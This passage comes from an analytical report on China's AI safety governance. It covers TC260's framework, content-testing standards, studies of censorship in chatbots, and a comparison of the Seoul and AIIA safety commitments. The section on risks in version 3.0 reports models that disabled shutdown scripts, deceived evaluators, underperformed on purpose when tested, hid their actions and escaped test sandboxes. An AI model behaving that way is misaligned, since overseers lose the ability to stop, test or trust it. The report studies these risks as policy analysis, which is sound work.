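| 1.0 (2024) | Risks, countermeasures and safety guidelines | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Finer classes of risk; principles for grading risk; "preventing loss of control" as a principle | This could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence |
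| 3.0 (2026) | Separate treatment of agents and robots; an appendix on managing agents' risks | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and some models have reportedly resisted shutdown |

In 2024 the drafters said only that loss of control could not be ruled out. By 2026 they were describing early signs of it in existing models, so they had updated their assessment of the risk as well as the list of products.

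### Version 3.0: principles and risks

TC260 sets out five principles, with these headings in its own English version:

1. "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety." Regulators should tolerate new technology and use sandboxes, meaning supervised trials that leave room for mistakes. They should act promptly on risks to the public, to national security or to human survival.
2. "Risk-oriented and agile governance." Regulators should grade risks, match their measures to the grade, and keep adjusting as the technology changes.
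3. "Integrating technology and management for coordinated response." Model developers, service providers and users each have their own safety duties.
4. "Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits." Countries should coordinate their rules and standards, partly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai.
5. "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control." AI should always remain under human control, with laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep it there.

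Much of the fifth principle repeats Xi's July speech word for word. The preface also claims to rest on a guiding principle, "safe and controllable", whose full wording is the heading of Xi's second proposal in that speech. The phrase therefore came from the country's leader, and the analysis of risks was organised under it rather than being its source. This gives the phrase political weight, but an engineer learns more about its meaning from the risks that TC260 lists.

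TC260 sorts these risks into three classes by where they arise. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include false answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and flaws in chips or software. TC260 also counts foreign export controls here, as a supply-chain risk. Application risks come from the use of AI, for example in agents, robots or cyberattacks. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include AI escaping human control.

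Loss of control also appears outside the derivative class. TC260's inherent risks include models that take permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their isolated test environment to get a better score and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to control a model, interrupt it or trust a safety test. It also warns, under application risks, that an agent with a legitimate goal might decide by itself to attack a computer system.

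These passages describe a machine that does not do what its users and makers tell it to do, which is the same problem that worries Western safety researchers. They are the best evidence that "safe and controllable" is about more than censorship or foreign suppliers.

### Grading risks and managing agents

Regulators and companies should grade a system's risk by the setting in which people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. An agent that helps one student with homework would score low on setting and scale, while the same model controlling a city's electricity would score high on both.

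This approach suits ordinary products better than dangerous capabilities. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends mainly on the model, and only one of the three measures, the level of intelligence, concerns the model itself. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) also object that grading by setting assumes people can identify and classify a risk in advance, whereas AI risks often shift with the context or emerge only in use. They still think it is the easiest approach to turn into policy, and note that the European Union's AI Act uses it too.

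Agents receive the closest attention. TC260 groups their risks under four headings:

- identity and permissions, as when an attacker hijacks an agent's credentials or its owner gives it too much access
- reasoning and planning, as when an agent misunderstands a request or an attacker diverts it to another goal
- the use of tools, including plug-ins that someone has tampered with
- memory, which an attacker can steal or corrupt

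The nine-page Chinese appendix on managing these risks is three times as long as the one on grading. In the first part of the CCTV interview, Wen explained this emphasis by saying that earlier digital systems mostly copied activity from the physical world into a virtual one, whereas agents and robots carry actions from the virtual world into the physical one. An agent can act on its own mistake, whereas a wrong answer on a screen has no effect until someone acts on it.

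### Control from design to withdrawal

Under version 3.0, companies should build safety requirements into the design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal of a product, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). TC260 gives separate guidance to the people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. The reasoning is that a mistake at one stage can grow at the next. Even a perfect test before launch cannot catch an attack that corrupts an agent's memory a month later.

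Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the broadcaster that companies should test their own systems, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should recheck and make spot inspections. Li said testers should also change the content and settings of their tests as the technology develops. In the same report, however, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre said there was an urgent need to fill gaps in routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are fairly basic parts of life-cycle control, so the system Li described was still partly a plan in September 2026.

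Yang and colleagues at Fudan see a more general problem with life-cycle governance. They like that it brings ethics into every stage, but they argue that developers update large models and agents continuously, so the stages are less separate than the method assumes. Its tools also turn easily into reports, audit records and checklists, which they call "paper compliance" (纸面合规).

Open weights are even harder to fit into the scheme, because the developer largely gives up control over operation and withdrawal, the last two stages of the life cycle. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms. But it also criticises closed models, because outsiders find them hard to audit and users can't adjust their safety rules. The Straits Times reports a similar argument for openness from Chinese developers, who say that security teams can inspect and modify open models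 for defence. Xi encouraged open source in the first of the four July proposals and asked for AI to be controllable in the second, but didn't explain how to reconcile the two.

### Who has the final say

In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents, which state that users should keep final authority over an agent's autonomous decisions. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines also require developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The June guide from Xinhuanet and CAICT applies the principle of human authority to specific fields. A person must review any operation that moves money, and an agent's medical advice may not replace a licensed doctor's.

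This rule leaves someone accountable. If a bank clerk approves an agent's payment, the bank knows who made the decision, and the clerk has a chance to stop a mistake before the money leaves. A user can refuse a payment without understanding how the model reasons. The rule can also stay in place when the bank changes models, since the clerk's authority doesn't depend on which one the bank uses.

A formal right to decide may not give a person much control in practice. Yang and colleagues use the example of automated driving. The driver is supposed to take over at any moment, but a very reliable system makes the driver less alert and less able to handle an emergency. A clerk who has approved a hundred correct payments in a row could easily become less alert too. And in the shutdown incidents in version 3.0, models interfered with the mechanism for stopping them. A user's final say therefore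 depends on a working off switch, which someone has to test.

### What leaders and official writers say about loss of control

Xi referred directly to loss of control once in his July speech. Near the end, he argued that the faster AI advances, the more precisely regulators must judge their measures and the more promptly they must improve safeguards against losing control. On a visit to Washington in September, he repeated that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Neither statement describes how control might be lost or what a developer should do at the first sign of losing it.

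TC260 is more specific about how humans could lose control of AI. In the preface to version 3.0, it states that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and make recursive improvements, each helping to produce the next. Because of this tendency, TC260 warns that AI may outrun human control. It recommends "attention and vigilance" and calls for research into common rules on catastrophic AI risks. These are mild responses to a serious warning, although a standards committee probably has little power to go further.

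The bluntest official language appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors had probably noticed it.

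Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the essay does not call for a slowdown, and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It also notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence. However, the essay's reference to human survival is hard to read loosely.

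Qing Yuan's remedies are more cautious than the diagnosis. The essay recommends "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, along with safety red lines, but doesn't say where to draw them. On international cooperation, it proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival governments can't agree on everything at once. This may be realistic, but it postpones cooperation on the gravest risk the essay describes.

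### Whether control ever limits development

In the sentence introducing its five principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing and defusing safety risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点) of governance. A company choosing between an early release and another month of testing would get no clear instruction from that sentence, even if the two phrases can be read as compatible, with development as the country's main task and safety as the regulator's. Baidu's list puts control first, while TC260's text gives innovation at least equal priority.

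On paper, control can limit development. The first of the five principles calls for prompt measures against risks, including risks to human survival, but it doesn't specify the measures or the evidence that would trigger them. According to Chen and Gu, the May guidelines on agents put safety and controllability first among their basic principles, ahead of innovation. Officials also say China is speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

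The official reply is that this is a false choice. According to the Xinhua commentary, safety serves development, much as a steady horse gets further than one that falls. This is probably right for most AI products. A bank will use an agent more if it can stop the agent, and a developer that fixes a weakness early avoids a serious failure. But the reply doesn't cover a developer that has built a very capable model it can't yet control. That developer has to either hold back and fall behind competitors or go ahead and accept the risk. Wen's dynamic balance would mean stricter safeguards in that case, but Wen did not identify a level of risk at which a developer should stop.

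Beijing's reaction to proposals for a slowdown suggests that it doesn't want to set such a level now. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", as Lee reports. But President Trump opposed the idea too, and neither government agreed to a slowdown when Xi visited, so this is weak evidence that China is especially reluctant. A government might also reject a rival's proposal and still restrain its own companies.

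Those companies do not sound restrained about self-improving AI. The LessWrong post reports that by November the model developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". TC260 had asked people to be vigilant about self-improving AI.

Yang and colleagues are less confident than Wen that regulators can match safeguards to risk. They think that grading and managing risks works for ordinary AI but fails for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. With superintelligence, they argue, nobody can reasonably estimate how likely a harm is. But they also warn that excessive regulation can stifle innovation. They propose an ethical contract between people and AI, under which a system would suspend any conflict and leave humans to decide it. That would preserve the human final say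 without setting a limit on development. Xi's July speech doesn't set one either. Qing Yuan comes closer with the red lines in *Qiushi*, but doesn't specify where they are, so a developer could not apply them.

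## The view that "controllable" means controlled by the state

Foreign critics often read "safe and controllable" as a promise to the government. In their view, the state decides what an AI system may tell the public and whose technology it runs on, and a company keeps its promise by complying. Several specialists hold parts of this view. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) translated China's generative AI standards and concluded that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Nancy Yu argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2024 that in China, alignment training, which developers elsewhere use to fit a model to human values, has become "a powerful tool for the Chinese government". *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the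 country's AI rules as an extension of its existing censorship.

These writers criticize rules for chatbots, not the slogan "safe and controllable," so extending their criticism to the slogan needs a separate argument. The best one is that a vague promise means whatever a company has to do to satisfy it. Chinese ethics principles come with no tests, but the rules on generative AI do, and many of those tests concern forbidden content.

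### The Interim Measures and model filing

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. According to Pan and Xu, it also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The last prohibition is very broad, since an accurate account of a protest or a famine could harm a country's image.

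Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before launch. This favours the critics' reading, because the duty depends on influence over the public, not dangerous capability. A modest chatbot that discusses the news with thousands of people has to go through the process, but a far more capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory apparently does not, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. Pan and Xu say the Measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release, which goes further than Article 17 as they describe it.

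The system has grown quickly. Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024. By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Another 955 applications had been registered with local CAC offices, a separate procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed. Products already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

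In September and October alone, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. The CAC therefore has a long and fairly current list of China's public chatbots. The numbers suggest that filing blocks few products, though the notice doesn't include the number of failed applications.

### What the required tests measure

TC260 wrote the detailed requirements, first as a technical document in February 2024 and then as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The text in force is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

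- eight violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health
- two failures in sensitive services such as medicine: gross inaccuracy and answers that are no use

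A provider builds its own banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The standard sets minimum sizes and pass rates.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions covering the values and discrimination risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
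| Questions to answer | 500 questions on China's political system, history, culture and other subjects | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% rate is a requirement in the body of the standard, while the two refusal rates come from an appendix marked "for reference". The 90% test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so a company can't pass it by adding a list of banned words to a model that would otherwise fail. The company must also keep such a list, with at least 10,000 keywords, and update it weekly. Each values risk needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100, but there is no minimum for privacy or the other risks. Weekly updates make more sense for political news than for age discrimination, which changes slowly.

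The rules prioritize values and discrimination risks by requiring at least 50 questions in the bank on each of them, but only 20 on each of the others. Two of the 31 risks concern privacy and personal information, so a bank of 2,000 questions could include as few as 40 on them. A model that answered all 40 badly would still score about 98% if it answered the rest well.

Three of the values risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. A model could also fail every question on these three and still pass the 90% test, which must include only 150 questions on them. But unlike privacy, these risks are also covered by the refusal test. The model would probably fail that test, because at least 60 of its 500 questions cover these risks and a model may miss only 5%.

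The questions a model must answer also support the critics' view. They cover subjects such as China's political system, its image and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail. The answers must also avoid the 31 risks. In effect, the state wants chatbots to discuss Chinese politics within approved limits, which requires closer control than keeping them silent on the subject would.

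### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu measured the results with 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones each question in 100 separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o were from 2025.

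When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another discussed the government's management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range, so inaccuracy is weaker evidence of censorship than refusal is.

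Pan and Xu then considered other explanations. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training data isn't the whole cause. The gap also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, where the Chinese models should still have done badly if they were simply less able. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused least. This is consistent with the rules having changed companies' behaviour, though one model can't establish this.

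Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals. Their supplement dates the questions to June 2023, so the study doesn't test newer controversies or the models of late 2026. They also chose many of the questions because China had censored the subject, so the 36% refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the models refuse ordinary questions. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and the CAC's own reports also suggest that regulation is the cause. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that companies such as 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

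Yu had earlier made a smaller but more direct comparison between versions of the same model on a Chinese platform and on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qianwen gave an answer defending the right to mock national leaders. On the Chinese platform, it answered that this depended on the type of government, and when Yu asked about China in particular, it answered that free speech was not a universal value. Answers sometimes changed when Yu repeated a question, so the comparison is only illustrative. But it suggests that some of the control is in the service built around a model, which users can avoid by downloading the model.

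*Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) examines Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market. Some of these models still gave answers that conformed to Chinese political correctness. A Japanese company using such a model controls its weights but also inherits some of the limits that Chinese developers trained into them.

### Self-reliance as a safety requirement

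Critics also point to supply, where AI safety documents mix security with Chinese ownership, as the 2014 bank rules did. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) told providers to assess the supply chain for their chips, software, tools and computing power, with particular attention to "supply continuity and stability". CSET singled this out as a notable addition, since the October 2023 draft had not included it.

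TC260 left the clause out of the 2025 standard but returned to the idea in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" block the global AI supply chain. It warns of a serious risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will be cut off as a result. This passage comes directly after entries on hidden backdoors in chips and flaws in software components.

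A cut-off can threaten safety in the ordinary sense, for example if an AI system that a hospital relies on stops receiving security updates. But TC260 also complains about barriers to development, and failing to obtain the newest chips doesn't make an existing model more dangerous. If anything, a developer with fewer chips would be slower to build a model that it couldn't control. This part of the clause is about China's ability to compete, which is far from what "safety" ordinarily means.

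Purchasing rules have moved in the same direction. In late 2025 the government told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. *China* (2025), an entry in the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert, lists the measure as in force, with no end date. By June 2026 Beijing was drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of data centres running on 80% domestic technology (Constantin, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, 2026).

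Software followed in January 2026, when the authorities told Chinese companies to stop using security products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. The Times of Israel's *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* lists VMware, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point among them. The official concern was that the software could collect and transmit confidential information, according to Aaj News' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). This is a normal concern because security products often have deep access to a company's network, but a single notice covering about a dozen firms from two countries looks more like a policy of independence than a judgement on each product.

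Each order is known from two unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't establish how many companies received the software notice. It is therefore unclear whether officials used the words "safe and controllable" to justify the orders. The orders clearly take a choice away from the buyer. The chip order applies even if the owner of a half-planned data centre thinks an Nvidia chip is safer and easier to manage.

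### Other aims in the same rules

The main reply to the critics is that one word can cover several aims. Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", a Chinese committee can list a chip embargo alongside a model that doesn't follow instructions without thinking they are the same problem. Most of the inherent risks in version 3.0 are technical, so it would be a misreading to interpret the whole document through its supply clause.

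The filing tests also protect ordinary users. Under the Standardization Administration of China's standard, providers need consent or another legal basis to train on people's personal information. Assessors check samples of at least 4,000 items, and one violation is enough to fail, so the standard treats privacy much more strictly here than in the question bank. Users must have a convenient way to stop a company training on what they type, for example within four clicks. If a service is suitable for children, guardians must be able to limit the time spent on it, and it may not sell children things they are too young to buy. Nine of the 31 risks concern discrimination, which gets at least 450 test questions, slightly more than the 400 for core socialist values.

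The 2025 standard now in force is also less openly political than its predecessor. In 2024 TC260 prohibited training on information that China blocks online and told providers to guide models towards "positive" content, but the 2025 standard contains neither rule. CSET acknowledges that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are widely recognised abroad.

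But the rules do not seem to have been equally effective against every kind of risk. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested models for the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, using a benchmark based on TC260's list of risks. DeepSeek-R1 refused 94% of the questions that invited it to violate core socialist values, but only 32% of those that invited discrimination. The best model overall, from Alibaba's Qwen series, refused 91% and 60% respectively.

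Companies may have worked hardest on the answers that could get them into political trouble. A more innocent explanation is that requests for discriminatory advice can be harder to recognise than calls for terrorism, which also count as values violations. R1 did much worse at identifying values violations in multiple-choice questions, scoring 65%, so even its political training was uneven. The test dates from February 2025, before the standard took effect, and it can't show how filed services perform now.

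The reply has a larger gap on severe risks. In 2024 TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that helps with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard leaves the advice out. Some weapons questions might fall under terrorism or illegal content, but none of the standard's 31 risks is about a model escaping human control, and none of its tests checks whether a model can be shut down.

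### Western governments and American models

Defenders can also point out that China is not alone in treating AI as a matter of national security. In August 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese-made devices in data centres (Stan (2026), in *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres*). By November a new US rule had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in data centres abroad (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This is close to the kind of disruption that TC260 had described two months earlier. China's wish for its own chips is therefore a predictable response to American policy and needn't have anything to do with censorship.

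The comparison works less well for content, although American models do show some political bias about China. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reported two studies of this bias. In one, published in *Nature*, researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers also trained an older Meta model on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, and its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

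The second study came from the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The Board asked ten models, nearly all American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi but wrote all five about President Trump.

These results complicate the critics' case because they show that a model can favour Beijing without any order from the CAC. A Chinese model trained on Chinese text would probably lean the same way even without the filing requirement. But neither study found a government requiring an American company to restrict its model, and the *Nature* study traces the bias to Chinese state media. Chinese developers have the same source of bias, and they are also legally required to restrict their models and have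 them tested.

### Which documents put the state first

The documents differ a good deal in whose control they serve: that of users, companies, the state or humanity.

| Document or order | Who gains control, and over what | Is state control the main aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Articles 4 and 17 | The state, over what AI tells the public | Yes |
| 2025 standard: values, keyword and refusal tests | Mainly the state, over content | Yes, though the tests also cover discrimination |
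| 2025 standard: consent, children and backdoors | Users, over their data and their children's use; companies, over their models | No |
| Framework 3.0: supply clause | The state, over access to technology | Yes, in the sense of independence from other states |
| Orders on chips and security software | The state, over what organisations buy | Yes |
| Framework 3.0: deception and resistance to shutdown | Companies, over their models; humanity, over AI | No |
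| The AIIA's 2019 draft pledge, Article 5 | People, over a system they may need to take over | No |
| Baidu's highest principle, as Robin Li explained it in 2018 | The maker or user of a car, against hackers | No |

The critics are therefore right about the rules that chatbot companies have to meet before launch, and largely right about purchasing, but wrong if they mean that the phrase refers only to state control. The word "controllable" doesn't appear in CSET's English version of the 2025 standard, the document with the most exact content tests. The texts that explain the word, such as the AIIA's pledge and Li's speech, mostly describe a person's control over a machine.

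For a company, however, human control and state control are hard to separate. Baidu may sincerely mean that a driver should be able to stop a hacked car, but it also runs a chatbot under the Interim Measures, and in 2023 that chatbot refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions. Users can't tell from Baidu's highest principle whether a refusal protects them or the government.

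## The view that Chinese and Western safety commitments have converged

China's chatbot rules have no close Western equivalent, but the voluntary promises Chinese companies have made since the end of 2024 are similar to those of Western developers. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) called this similarity a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards.

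Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the Seoul commitments with the AIIA commitments. Sixteen companies made the first set at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies made the second that December, through the alliance that had drafted the 2019 pledge. In both texts, companies promise to red-team their models (have testers attack them to find weaknesses), be open about what the models can and can't do, and make people inside the company responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer saw good reasons to believe that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

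Singer's argument is more cautious than the article's title. Singer noted that the Seoul text, unlike the Chinese one, centres on red lines, and hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit two weeks later. Singer discussed what companies had promised and where this might lead, but did not claim that they had begun to behave alike.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

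The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses a model's severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, and what it will do if those safeguards fall short. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies agreed to publish their plans as safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

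The text leaves companies much discretion. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, judges whether a risk is still below them, and may withhold some commercially sensitive details from the public. The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, which match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind its rivals could argue that none of its models qualified.

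### How the AIIA commitments compare

The Chinese companies endorsed their safety commitments on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has the full English text. The six commitments cover safety teams and risk management, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research.

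| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Across the life cycle, including before release; should consider outside evaluations as appropriate | Across the life cycle, with clear processes for finding and reducing risks |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By experts, before a release or update; priority to general abilities and to fields such as healthcare and finance |
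| Thresholds | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Not developing or deploying | Yes, if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | No such promise |
| Security of weights | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Weights not mentioned; encrypted operational data and regular penetration tests |
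| Transparency | A published safety framework; public reports on abilities and limits; more detail for governments | Disclosure of safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, for example in model documentation |
| Governance | Internal roles, responsibilities and resources | A named leader and specialised teams |
| Open source | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The largest gap is that the AIIA's commitments include no promise to hold a model back. The AIIA's "baselines" could serve as thresholds if companies published them and said what they would do when a model crossed them, but the AIIA asked for neither. Suppose a company finds that its model is good at planning cyberattacks, modestly reduces the risk, notes the remaining risk in the documentation and releases the model. This would break the Seoul commitments if the remaining risk were above the company's own threshold,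 but it would probably not break the AIIA's.

Singer suggested that red lines might have seemed too restrictive in China at the time. The government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had done lasting damage.

The promises to test also differ more than they seem. The Seoul signatories agreed to look for severe threats, while the AIIA's priorities are a model's reasoning and its reliability in fields such as education and law. An unreliable medical chatbot can hurt people, but testing a chatbot's reliability doesn't show whether it could help someone make a weapon.

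Political content complicates the comparison further because 安全 covers it too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that 10 of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standard for generative AI, which includes political tests. Sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A company that ran only tests of this kind could truthfully say it had tested its model for 安全, and its promise would read much like Anthropic's or Google's in English.

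In other respects the AIIA asked for more than the Seoul text did. Signatories must name a leader responsible for safety, respond to attempts to poison their training data, and regularly try to break into their own infrastructure. The AIIA's text also covers open-source releases. The Seoul text omits them, although Meta and the French developer Mistral were already publishing the weights of their models. However, the AIIA didn't explain which measures would be "appropriate".

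### Who signed, and who delivered

According to Singer, the organisers of the Seoul summit approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. MLex (2025) reported that two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, ten days after Singer's article, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no later additions.

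| Commitments signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seoul only | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI |
| Both | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| AIIA only, December 2024 | 360, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), China Mobile, China Telecom AI, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent |
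| AIIA only, added by July 2025 | Honor, Qi An Xin, Sangfor, Vivo, ZTE |

Singer's hope therefore came partly true, but DeepSeek and the largest Chinese companies stayed out. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is on neither list. The Seoul group includes companies from South Korea and Abu Dhabi, so it isn't purely Western.

The Seoul signatories' record in publishing frameworks is mixed. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described global compliance as "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI could hardly have met the Paris deadline because they signed three days before the summit opened, but Zhipu had almost nine months. Among Western signatories, Mistral and Inflection AI appear to have published no framework by the deadline, and xAI had only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published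 theirs, so the Western record was still clearly better.

### The July 2025 disclosures

The AIIA text set no deadline for publishing anything, but CAICT later asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to two of the best-known Western frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

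In July, CAICT and the AIIA launched a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) judged them "relatively generic" and found little detail about individual companies. The signatories had therefore reported back within seven months, which several Seoul signatories had not. But the summaries didn't show what Baidu, for example, would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that CAICT used as examples are meant to answer that question, so they were considerably more demanding than the published summaries.

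### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The commitments reappeared on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese institutions had launched it around the Paris summit in February and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, three AI laboratories including Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two think tanks under the industry ministry, including CAICT.

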